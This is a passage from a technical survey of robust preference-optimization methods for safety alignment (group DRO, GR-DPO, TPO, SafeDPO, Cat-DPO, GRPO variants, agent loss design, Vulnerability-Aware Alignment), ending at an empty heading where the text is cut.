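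Their convergence bounds are better when the categories are drawn equally than when they are drawn in proportion to their size. The expected error after T steps shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for group DRO. For proportional sampling, the bound is also proportional to √(N/N_min), where N is the total number of pairs and N_min is the number in the smallest category. For equal sampling, the proof has √K in place of that factor, where K is the number of categories. With ten categories, the smallest of which holds 1% of the pairs, proportional sampling needs ten times as many steps as equal sampling for the same guarantee. If all categories are the same size, the two bounds are equal.

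The 1/√T rate holds for a convex loss, and Ramesh and colleagues show that the DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies. In such a policy, a fixed function φ turns each prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers, and the probability of the answer is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Training adjusts only θ, which corresponds to fine-tuning the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest. Safety fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout the network, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

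### GR-IPO, the squared-loss version

DPO has no natural stopping point. A typical dataset contains one judgement per pair, which looks like evidence that judges would always prefer the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain preference implies an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling as h grows and the model can push the rejected answer's probability toward zero regardless of β. Identity preference optimization, or IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with

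( h − 1/(2β) )²,

which gives h a finite target. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety alignment with DPO, describes the purpose as keeping the margin between the two answers from growing without limit and so reducing overfitting. GR-IPO minimizes the largest of the groups' average IPO losses. For log-linear policies, each model update with fixed weights is a weighted linear regression with an exact solution.

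The squared loss also affects the category weights. With β = 0.01 the target for h is 50, so each pair starts with a loss of 2,500 instead of 0.69, and the weight step size has to be far smaller. Ramesh and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their language model experiment. The squared loss also penalizes overshooting. If training moves h to 100 on every self-harm pair, that category has a loss of 2,500 again and may count as the worst, even though the model strongly favours the safe answers.

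### Tests on synthetic data and survey answers

Ramesh and colleagues first compared both versions with ordinary DPO and IPO and with inverse-frequency weighting on small artificial problems. These had two groups, 300 preference pairs and a log-linear policy, and were run over 20 random seeds. When the groups differed in difficulty, or in both size and difficulty, the robust methods had clearly lower worst-group loss. When the groups differed only in size, inverse-frequency weighting did nearly as well as the robust methods, and in one variant it matched GR-IPO exactly. This fits the earlier point that fixed weights can correct for size but not for difficulty.

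In another variant, GR-IPO lowered the worst group's validation loss, but its actions scored worse on the true reward than those of ordinary IPO. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO did best on true reward in that variant.

They tested only GR-IPO on a language model, Gemma-2B. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains multiple-choice survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each option. They used 309 to 712 questions for each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country, the preferred answer was the letter of that country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was the letter of another option chosen at random. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with either IPO or GR-IPO, and they repeated the comparison with five seeds.

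GR-IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group, where accuracy is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst groups. Training raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, on which the model had been least accurate after supervised fine-tuning, and lowered the weights of the other three. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five and Egypt is close to second, so a shortage of examples would not explain their poor results.

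The experiment gives modest support for the method. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 31 questions for China, so one answer changes China's accuracy by about three percentage points. For IPO, the learning rate fell when the average validation loss stopped improving, while for GR-IPO it fell when the worst group's loss stopped improving. Some of the benefit could come from this difference and not from the category weights. The language model test also had no inverse-frequency baseline. Its answers were single letters, which are much easier to learn than a refusal that must stay consistent across many phrasings.

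Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the groups could also be topics or tasks, such as helpful and harmful instances, but they did not test this. They expect GR-DPO to have no significant advantage over ordinary preference optimization when the groups are similar in size and difficulty. A developer can check both conditions before adopting GR-DPO by counting the pairs in each harm category and comparing the categories' losses after an ordinary DPO run.

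### Trading the worst case against the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing only the maximum may be too conservative and hurt average performance. They propose a mixture of the two objectives,

(1 − χ) × Σ μ_g L_g + χ × max over g of L_g,

where χ lies between 0 and 1 and the μ_g are fixed weights that sum to one. Setting χ to 0 gives a fixed weighting and setting it to 1 gives GR-DPO. If each μ_g is the category's share of the data, χ = 0 is average-loss training.

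The mixture gives category g a total weight of (1 − χ)μ_g + χq_g, so its weight can't fall below (1 − χ)μ_g. With ten categories, equal μ_g and χ = 0.5, each category's weight stays between 0.05 and 0.55. This is useful when one category has stopped improving, because the other nine still share at least 45% of the weight.

A small χ can change which model has the lower loss under the mixture. Of the two models compared in the first section, the second was 0.2 points worse on average but 16 points better in the worst category. If losses track failure rates, the second model has the lower loss for any χ above about 0.012. The threshold would differ for other pairs of models. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

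### TPO

GR-DPO protects against changes in the mix of groups but treats the data inside each group as fixed. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add protection against two further changes: different wording of the prompts and different preferences between the same answers. Each training step has three stages:

1. For every pair, TPO shifts the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its text inside the model) a little in the direction that raises the loss.
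2. It computes each group's loss on the shifted prompts and applies the exponentiated gradient update to the group weights. It then moves the weights back, if necessary, to within a set distance of the groups' shares in the training data.
3. It updates the model on the weighted loss.

TPO protects against changed preferences by adding a penalty to the loss. If a preference label is wrong, the loss should be log(1 + e^M) instead of log(1 + e^(−M)), where M = βh, and the difference is M. An adversary who can flip a fraction ρ of the labels therefore adds ρM to the loss whenever M is positive. With this penalty, the loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05 and 1.4 for ρ = 0.2. Like IPO, TPO gives the margin a finite target, but it can set a different ρ, and so a different target, for each group.

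Jian and Yang built their main test from short English social media posts labeled with emotions. A model completed the opening words of a post eight times, and the completions were scored by a reward model that rewarded mostly fear and some anger. The best and worst completions formed a pair, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into six groups. The groups' shares of the training data ranged from 3% to 40%, but were equal in one of the test conditions. The table gives preference accuracy in percent for that condition, averaged over three seeds.

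| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.80 | 76.15 | 88.23 | 83.44 |
| TPO with group weights only | 82.96 | 76.76 | 88.61 | 83.39 |
| Full TPO | 84.61 | 81.65 | 89.11 | 83.50 |

Group weights alone made almost no difference to the worst group. They added 0.6 points on Qwen, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds, and nothing on Llama. Most of full TPO's improvement on Qwen seems to come from the shifted prompts, since that layer alone reached 80.43%. Averaged over four kinds of changed test data, full TPO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.3 to 4.7 points on three of the four models, but by only 0.45 points on Llama-3.2-1B.

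Jian and Yang describe GR-DPO as a special case of their group-only variant, but the version they tested could not reweight groups as strongly. The settings they searched let the group weights differ from the training shares by at most 0.2 in total. The smallest group, with 3% of the data, could never have a weight above 0.23, whereas GR-DPO could give it nearly all the weight. They also chose the settings by average accuracy on validation data, which favours settings that do little for the worst group. The result is therefore evidence that mild reweighting did not help on this task, but weaker evidence about GR-DPO itself.

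In a run with Llama-3.2-1B on two H100 graphics processors, the group weights added about 3.5 minutes to ordinary DPO, while all three layers together added 14.9 minutes. Jian and Yang also prove a bound on how far the trained parameters are from the ideal ones, again for log-linear policies. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples in that group.

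### Why a low preference loss does not ensure refusal

Preference accuracy and preference loss measure how a model ranks two given answers. Safety depends on what the model writes on its own, which can differ a lot from the answers it ranks higher.

Part of the problem is that the DPO loss measures change from the reference model. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, whether the reference model almost always refuses the request or almost always complies. The category with the highest loss is therefore the one that has improved least during training, which need not be the one with the most harmful answers. Suppose the reference model makes a particular harmful answer e³⁰ times as probable as the safe one. Ratios this large are possible because the probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens. With β = 0.1, training can lower the loss to 0.10 by raising h to 22.5, but the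 harmful answer is then still about 1,800 times as probable as the safe one.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trace this in *C-3DPO* to an underspecified problem, in which many different models satisfy the same preference data. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time, gives the rejected harmful answer 40% of the time and says something else in the remaining 20%. After training, these figures are 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%. With β = 1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.01, although the model refuses only a quarter as often as before. Whether it is now safer depends entirely on what the other answers contain, which the loss does not measure.

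Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, use DPO's gradient to show why it teaches refusal poorly. The gradient terms for both answers are multiplied by σ(−βh), which shrinks as the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one. At βh = 5 it is about 1% of its starting value. Training can reach that point mainly by making the harmful answer less probable, and then does very little to make the safe answer more probable. The resulting model has learned to avoid certain text but lacks a strong tendency to refuse when an attacker uses a new phrasing or gets it to begin a harmful answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites similar findings from inside the network, suggesting that DPO teaches models to bypass harmful behaviour from pretraining without removing it.

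GR-DPO has these problems too and can make them worse. If the loss on cybercrime falls quickly because the model learns to avoid the specific harmful answers in the dataset, GR-DPO gives cybercrime less weight, even if the model still complies with most new cybercrime requests. Developers using GR-DPO should therefore sample answers in every category during training and compare the failure rates with the losses. If the two rank the categories differently, the losses are a poor basis for the weights.

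Zhao and colleagues split the objective into two parts. One trains the model to refuse, even after it has produced part of a harmful answer, and the other lowers the probability of harmful content. The refusal part doesn't weaken when the harmful answer becomes improbable. A developer could compute this combined loss for each harm category and minimize the largest, though Zhao and colleagues did not study harm categories as groups.

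### One safety constraint per category

A different approach is to set a limit on unsafe answers in each category and otherwise train for helpfulness. Let J(π) be the average helpfulness reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let U_g(π) be the share of the model's answers in category g that are unsafe, and τ_g the highest share the developer will tolerate. The problem is to

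maximize J(π) subject to U_g(π) ≤ τ_g for every category g.

The standard method is to give each constraint a multiplier λ_g, which is never negative, and form the Lagrangian

J(π) − Σ λ_g ( U_g(π) − τ_g ).

The model tries to make this large. After each round, a multiplier rises if its category is over the limit and falls if it is under:

λ_g ← max( 0, λ_g + η ( U_g − τ_g ) ).

The multipliers look much like the category weights q, and there is an exact connection. Minimizing the largest category loss is the same as minimizing a number t subject to L_g ≤ t for every category. The Lagrangian of that problem is

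t + Σ λ_g ( L_g − t ) = Σ λ_g L_g + t ( 1 − Σ λ_g ).

Because the limit t can take any value, the minimum is finite only if the multipliers sum to one. The terms in t then cancel, leaving the weighted loss of group DRO. The category weights q are therefore the multipliers of a problem that minimizes the limit. When the developer fixes the limits in advance, the multipliers no longer have to sum to one.

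For example, each category might have a limit of 5%, with failure rates of 2% for fraud, 4% for self-harm and 12% for cybercrime. With η = 10 and all multipliers at zero, the first update raises cybercrime's multiplier to 0.7 and leaves the others at zero. If cybercrime's failure rate then drops to 4% and stays there, its multiplier falls by 0.1 per update and reaches zero after seven updates. From then on, training optimizes only helpfulness unless some category goes back over its limit. Under a worst-category objective, training always targets the category with the highest failure rate, so at these rates it would keep trying to reduce self-harm and cybercrime failures, even if the developer considered the rates acceptable and would rather have a more helpful model.

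Constraints and q weights also behave differently when every category has a high failure rate. If all three categories fail at 12%, all three multipliers rise, and safety counts for more against helpfulness. The q weights stay at one third each, because they only divide a fixed total among the categories.

Limits can reflect how serious a harm is, such as 0.1% for help with biological weapons and 5% for tailored legal advice, whereas a plain maximum treats equal losses as equally bad. However, someone has to choose the limits. If a limit is impossible to meet, the multiplier keeps growing and eventually outweighs helpfulness, which may produce a model that refuses too much. Group DRO also puts nearly all its weight on a category that cannot improve, but that weight can't exceed one.

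### Turning the multipliers into safety margins

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, applies one such constraint to all unsafe answers together. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) say in *BSO* that it requires separate reward and cost models, reinforcement learning and repeated updates of the multiplier. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) brought the multiplier into DPO and avoided reinforcement learning, but it still needs trained reward and cost models and builds a new preference dataset for each value of the multiplier. *SafeDPO* needs neither model. It uses only preference pairs, a safety label for each answer, and one extra setting that applies to all the data.

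Nguyen and colleagues show how that setting follows from a penalty on unsafe answers, and their derivation also works with a different penalty in each category. Let s(x, y) be 1 if an answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let p_g be category g's share of the prompts. Collecting the terms of the Lagrangian that concern category g shows that each unsafe answer there costs C_g = λ_g / p_g. The division by p_g makes up for the small number of prompts in a rare category. The best model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

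π_ref(y|x) × exp( [ r(x, y) − C_g s(x, y) ] / β ).

Solving for the difference in helpfulness between two answers and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

−log σ( βh + C_g ( s_w − s_l ) ),

where s_w and s_l are the safety labels of the preferred and rejected answers. With the same C for every category, this is the SafeDPO loss. When the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, the expression inside σ becomes βh − C_g. The penalty has turned into a margin that the safe answer must exceed. With C_g = 2, a pair at βh = 2 still has a loss of 0.69, whereas ordinary DPO would give it 0.13.

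The margin partly corrects the fading gradient that Zhao and colleagues identified. At βh = 3, the factor on the update is 0.05 without a margin and 0.27 with C_g = 2, so the pair keeps influencing the model for longer. But the factor starts at 0.5 in ordinary DPO and cannot exceed 1, so a margin can at most double a pair's influence at the start of training, whereas a category weight can multiply it many times. If a category is weak because it supplies 1% of the pairs, a margin alone may be too little, and a developer could combine it with balanced sampling.

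Very large penalties also made training numerically unstable for Nguyen and colleagues. They use a moderate C and get most of the effect of a large one by editing the data. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, and if both are unsafe, they drop the pair. Dropping pairs could hurt a weak category. If a dataset had 1,000 pairs each on fraud and cybercrime, and both answers were unsafe in 10% of the fraud pairs and 70% of the cybercrime pairs, the edit would leave 900 fraud pairs and 300 cybercrime pairs. Writing new safe answers for the 700 dropped cybercrime prompts would keep them in the training data.

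### Cat-DPO

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, apply the idea to harm categories. They object that most preference methods reduce safety to a single number applied equally to every pair. They instead set one constraint per category and derive a version of DPO with a separate safety margin for each. A category's margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model improves there.

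Cat-DPO's margin behaves like a multiplier, and the signal that moves it is closer to what developers care about than the one GR-DPO uses. GR-DPO raises a category's weight when the preference loss is high, while Cat-DPO tightens a margin when the model gives unsafe responses. In the cybercrime case above, where the loss is low but the model still complies, GR-DPO would not raise the category's weight, but Cat-DPO would tighten the margin. The quality of this feedback depends on how well the judge identifies unsafe responses.

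Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six preference-learning methods on two language models. They report that Cat-DPO gave better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories. This is direct evidence on harm categories, and it suggests that adapting to each category need not reduce helpfulness.

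A smaller gap between the best and worst categories does not by itself show that the worst category became safer, because the gap also shrinks when the best category gets worse. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in its best category, 12% in its worst and 10% in each of eight others. If training changed those rates to 5%, 12% and 6%, the average would improve and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, but the worst category would be no safer. Showing that it became safer would require comparing its failure rate before and after training, using the same judge.

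## How does the method carry over to reinforcement learning and to agents?

Cat-DPO adjusts its margins according to what the model writes, but the model still learns from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers, so the loss for a harm category can be the failure rate itself:

F_g(π) = average of s(x, y) over the prompts x in category g and the answers y that π gives to them,

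where s(x, y) is again 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Worst-category training minimizes the largest F_g. If the judge that scores the answers gives graded rewards, the loss is minus the category's average reward.

This avoids a weakness of GR-DPO, whose loss can be low in a category where the model still complies with most requests. But developers now have to estimate each category's loss from a few samples. If each update uses 256 prompts, spread evenly over 19 categories, with four answers per prompt, each category gets about 54 answers. With a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually fall between 2% and 18%. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the actual range is wider.

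None of the experiments below, including those on safety data, grouped training prompts by harm category. Most used mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

### Where a category weight can act

The most direct option is to scale the gradient for the worst harm category, as in supervised fine-tuning. A developer can also draw more prompts from that category, which adds more varied examples but leaves less room in the batch for other prompts.

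The remaining option is to let the model make more attempts at each prompt. Training usually averages over a prompt's attempts, so extra ones don't increase its expected influence. They do make its contribution less noisy and raise the chance that at least one attempt is safe. That chance matters a lot in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind most of the recent work.

### When every attempt fails

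For each prompt, GRPO samples a set of G answers and compares them with each other. The "group" in its name is this set of answers and has nothing to do with harm categories. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the set) / (standard deviation of the set).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Suppose a model answers a cybercrime prompt eight times, with two safe answers (reward 1) and six unsafe ones (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each unsafe one −0.58. If all eight answers are unsafe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the prompt, however large the category weight, because the weight only multiplies the advantages.

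If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that G sampled answers include both safe and unsafe ones is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is 57% when p is 0.1, 8% when p is 0.01 and under 1% when p is 0.001. A worst-category objective puts its weight where p is low, which is where GRPO gets the least training signal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, observed this on safety data. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1, and half of the eight-answer sets were entirely unsafe. They also found that unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied during training. They attribute this to two other terms that GRPO often includes, an entropy bonus that rewards variety and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the advantages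 vanish, only these two terms remain. If they have equal strength and the model can reach only two unsafe answers, with starting probabilities of 80% and 20%, the probabilities at the optimum are 67% and 33%, so the unsafe answers become more varied but the model becomes no safer.

Prompts without a signal also shrink the update from the rest of the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that the gradient is an average over all attempts, including those with zero advantage. If half of the advantages are zero, the update is half as large as it would be without them. Cutting the zero-advantage share from about 40% to 28% made the measured gradient 1.16 times as large.

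### Getting a signal back

Sampling more answers per prompt helps if the model sometimes answers safely. If the probability of a safe answer is p = 0.05, a set of four answers contains both safe and unsafe ones 19% of the time, and a set of twelve does 46% of the time. At p = 0, no number of answers is enough. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes the general point that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour the model already produces for a prompt.

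The safe answer therefore has to come from outside the model's own attempts. Chen and colleagues add a supervised loss on a written safe answer to each harmful prompt, which provides a training signal even when all the model's attempts fail. They averaged the error over three sets of harmful prompts and one test of over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the average error was 15.5% with plain GRPO and 12.5% with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Three general remedies for vanishing advantages, which include no safe target answer, did slightly worse than plain GRPO. The full method, which also uses separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts, reached 1.9%.

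The written safe answers accounted for only part of that improvement. A version that only selected the attempts with the greatest contrast in advantage had an error of 5.2%, and adding the safe answers lowered it to 2.4%. Chen and colleagues don't report results by harm category, but a developer could write safe answers first for the categories where most sets of attempts are entirely unsafe.

Missing signals also distort the mix of categories. Suppose fraud and cybercrime have equal weights and each supplies 50 prompts to a batch. If 40 of the fraud prompts but only 10 of the cybercrime prompts have mixed answers, cybercrime supplies a fifth of the useful prompts instead of half. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a sampler that discards prompts without a signal and keeps drawing until each task has its intended share. Here, it would need about 250 cybercrime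 prompts to find 50 useful ones. The sampler stops after a set number of tries, so a category in which every attempt fails would still be missing.

They also point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right, so weights based on this loss may not distinguish the worst task from the best. They instead base the weights on each task's average reward and how fast performance on the task is improving. In a test on nine reasoning tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, their method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a GRPO variant that already replaces prompts that provide no training signal. Like harm categories, these tasks are fixed, named groups, but their answers are much easier to check.

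A method designed only to save computation can work against the worst category. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, predicts which prompts will produce the most varied rewards and trains mainly on those. With rewards of 0 and 1, variation is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. This raised the best accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 41.6% to 42.9% without generating extra answers. Applied across harm categories, the method would select few prompts from a category where the model answers safely once in a hundred attempts. The two ideas could be combined by using category weights to set the number of prompts from each category and expected variation to choose prompts within it. Prompts that give no training signal should stay in the pool because they may provide one later. In a study of search agents that Koyluoglu cites, about 20% of queries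 went from no signal to some signal during training.

### Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO

The main attempt to combine group DRO with GRPO is *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026). It proposes two separate methods and tests them on mathematics, not safety. Prompt-GDRO changes how much each group counts in the update, and Rollout-GDRO changes how many attempts each prompt in a group gets.

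Both sort problems into ten bins by difficulty, measured by a running record of how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem is correct. Problems change bins as the model improves, so the worst group is rather different from a weak harm category. The bottom bin always consists of problems the model almost never solves, because any problem it learns to solve moves to a higher bin. Training can empty that bin but can't raise its success rate much. A harm category such as cybercrime keeps the same prompts throughout training, so its failure rate can fall.

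Prompt-GDRO gives each bin a score S_b, a smoothed average of its recent losses, and multiplies the advantages of the bin's problems by exp(η_q × S_b), up to a cap of 15. It uses the mean loss per problem instead of the total, so that common bins don't get high scores just because they come up often. It also divides the score update by the bin's share of the batch, so that rare bins can also get high scores.

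This correction applies to the scores but not to the gradient, so a bin's influence still depends on its frequency as well as its weight. A bin with 1% of the problems and the maximum weight of 15 supplies only 13% of the weighted total if every other bin has a weight of 1. A developer with a rare harm category would also need to balance the sampling.

The scores also come from the GRPO loss, a choice Ramesh, Ji and colleagues warn against. The advantages of the answers to one prompt always add up to zero. When the current model has just written the answers, the loss is therefore zero for every prompt, apart from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it carries little information about how often the model fails. This may be why the weights favored problems the model already solved more often early in training. The January paper treats this as a strength, because such problems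 are the easiest to learn from. For harm categories, it would be safer to set the weights from the measured failure rate.

Rollout-GDRO gives each problem between 2 and 12 attempts, with an average of 4, so the total stays the same as in ordinary GRPO. In its theory, the number of attempts should be proportional to the square root of the variance that a bin's problems add to the gradient. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, the best split is 2 attempts and 6, which makes the combined variance 20% lower than with 4 each. The method reduces gradient variance within a fixed budget of attempts, but despite its name, it does not minimize the worst group's loss.

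The experiments used about 14,100 mathematics problems and three Qwen3 base models. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems where at least one of eight answers was correct, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
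| Qwen3-8B | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

The gains range from 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. They come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the performance of all three methods. They also measure overall performance, so they are weak evidence about the worst group. The only direct comparison of worst groups is a small side test of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark, where accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

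Pass@8 would be a poor measure of safety. A model that answers safely half the time gives at least one safe answer in eight tries 99.6% of the time, but an attacker who tries eight times gets at least one unsafe answer just as often. A safety version of the experiment should report the failure rate of single answers in each category, and perhaps the chance that all eight answers are safe.

### An earlier approach without category labels

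Before GRPO appeared, Zheng, Shen and colleagues tried group robustness in reinforcement learning (*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, 2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second model, the critic, predicts future reward. They had no group labels, so the critic learned to split the data into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. The language model then learned to earn high reward while keeping the difference between the groups small. Training also let it move further from the starting model on the harder data.

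GPT-4 compared the resulting answers to harmful prompts with those of ordinary PPO, which had a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new method won 40.4% of the comparisons and lost 25.9%, a margin of 14.5 points. Group DRO, using groups found in the same way, won 31.0% and lost 21.7%, a margin of 9.3 points. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the adjustable penalty from their method, its margin fell to 6.7 points. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the penalty rather than from the way it treats groups.

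Penalizing the difference between groups can also reward making the better group worse, which group DRO avoids. Group DRO's margin over PPO is mildly encouraging for safety, but the groups were easy and hard data, so the result does not show which kinds of harm improved.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also uses no labels. It gives extra weight to the answers with the highest harm scores, whichever prompts they come from, and several versions did better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench. This protects against the worst answers, but those may not come from the worst category. If the most harmful answers are all about weapons, a fraud category with frequent but milder failures gets little extra weight.

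### A category loss for agents

An agent's run is a trajectory, which is a sequence of messages, tool calls and results. One unsafe call can do all the damage, so the loss has to cover the whole sequence. A reasonable definition is

L_g(π) = average over runs in category g of [ max over t of c(a_t) ],

where c(a_t) rates the harm of action a_t from 0 to 1, given what the agent knew at the time. If c is always 0 or 1, L_g is the share of runs with at least one unsafe action. The maximum has a drawback, since after one action with a rating of 1 any further harm is free. Adding up the ratings would give the agent a reason to stop, but then several trivial mistakes could count as much as one serious one.

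Suppose a user asks an agent to send a file of survey results to three contractors, and the file turns out to contain customers' home addresses. The harm category is privacy violation, and the run could end in several ways:

| What the agent does | Refusal? | Unsafe action? | Task finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines immediately | Yes | No | No |
| Opens the file, sees the addresses and stops | Yes | No | No |
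| Asks whether to remove the addresses, and waits | No | No | Not yet |
| Removes the addresses and sends the file | No | No | Yes |
| Sends the file to one contractor, then declines to continue | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sends the file to all three | No | Yes | Yes, harmfully |

A loss that rewards only refusal scores three of these six cases wrongly. It penalizes the agent for asking and for removing the addresses, and it rewards the agent for declining after one contractor already has the addresses. AgentHarm's refusal judge has the same problem. If group DRO used such a loss, it could lower the weight of a category in which the agent regularly causes harm before refusing.

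Refusal training can miss unsafe actions for other reasons too. The request in the example looks harmless, and the problem appears only after the agent opens the file, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful opening requests has not practised the decision that matters. Supervised fine-tuning also averages its loss over tokens. If the decisive tool call takes up 20 of a run's 1,000 tokens, it gets 2% of the weight in the average, so the loss can be low even when the agent makes the wrong call.

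Asking the user for confirmation makes sense when the user has the authority to decide, as with deleting their own files, but it offers no protection when the user is planning a fraud, because that user will say yes. The loss should therefore count an otherwise unsafe action as safe after confirmation only in categories where the user's consent makes it acceptable. Each question should also carry a small penalty, or the agent may learn to ask before every step.

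### Learning from long runs

GRPO also lacks a training signal for agents when every run on a task ends in the same unsafe outcome, because a score for the final outcome can't rank the runs. *TRCA* (2026), a method for agents with long tasks, addresses this by also scoring individual steps. For example, one agent might check a file before sending it while the others send it unread. Scoring the check gives training something to reinforce, even though all of the runs are unsafe.

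*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes step-level GRPO, in which the model samples several continuations from the same point in a run. A safety developer could start just after the agent opens the file and sample eight next actions. All eight samples would then be of the decision that separates safe runs from unsafe ones, but there would still be no training signal if they were equally bad.

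Graded scores can also distort GRPO's updates, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven runs have a reward of −1 and one slightly less harmful run has −0.9. The better run gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a completely safe run would get among seven unsafe ones. Training then strongly reinforces a run that was almost as harmful as the others. Capping the advantage at zero for any run with a serious unsafe action would prevent this, but the category would again need safe examples from elsewhere.

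No published study appears to have trained an agent with group DRO over harm categories. The January 2026 paper mentions unsafe tool use only as a subject for future work. A study of agents would need more tasks per category than AgentHarm's ten base behaviours. If an agent took an unsafe action on three of ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Repeating the same ten tasks would not narrow that range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark includes.

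## Does worst-category training beat average-loss training?

No published study appears to have directly compared group DRO over harm categories with average-loss training. Such a test would fine-tune two identical models, one on the average loss and one on the worst harm category's loss, then compare their failure rates in their worst categories. Cat-DPO adjusts safety margins instead of loss weights, and the GR-DPO experiments used survey answers. The closest test of group DRO on refusal data groups examples by how easily a model forgets them.

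### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company first trains the model to answer harmful requests safely. A customer then uploads data for some other task, and training on it weakens the safe behaviour, especially if the data contains harmful examples. The paper's method, VAA, changes the company's safety training so that the safe behaviour better survives the customer's fine-tuning.

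VAA begins with a trial run in which the researchers fine-tune a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. During the run, they repeatedly test the model on its original safety prompts. If a prompt that used to get a safe answer gets a harmful one at any check, its example goes into the "vulnerable" group. All other examples go into the "invulnerable" group.

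A trial run is useful only if models forget the same examples under different conditions, because the company doesn't know what customers will upload. Chen, Han and colleagues found a large overlap in the forgotten examples across three fine-tuning tasks and across different amounts of harmful data. These examples were often types that were rare in the safety data, and the model's loss on them was more sensitive to small parameter changes.

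The safety training then applies group DRO to the two groups, with two changes to the algorithm described earlier. First, the weights q set how often each group is drawn instead of scaling its gradient. Before updating q, the algorithm divides the drawn group's loss by the group's probability of being drawn. The loss of a group drawn a tenth of the time is therefore multiplied by ten, which compensates for its less frequent updates.

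The second change is a perturbation of the model's parameters. For the chosen group, VAA moves the parameters a short distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and measures the loss there. The group's objective is

f(θ) = (1 − λ) ℓ(θ) + λ ℓ(θ + ε),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Later fine-tuning will also move the parameters, so VAA favours safe answers that survive a harmful shift. Suppose the vulnerable group's loss is 0.2 before the shift and 0.6 after it, while the other group's loss rises only from 0.25 to 0.3. At λ = 0.5, the objectives are 0.4 and 0.275. The vulnerable group counts as the worst even though its ordinary loss is lower.

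### What VAA achieved

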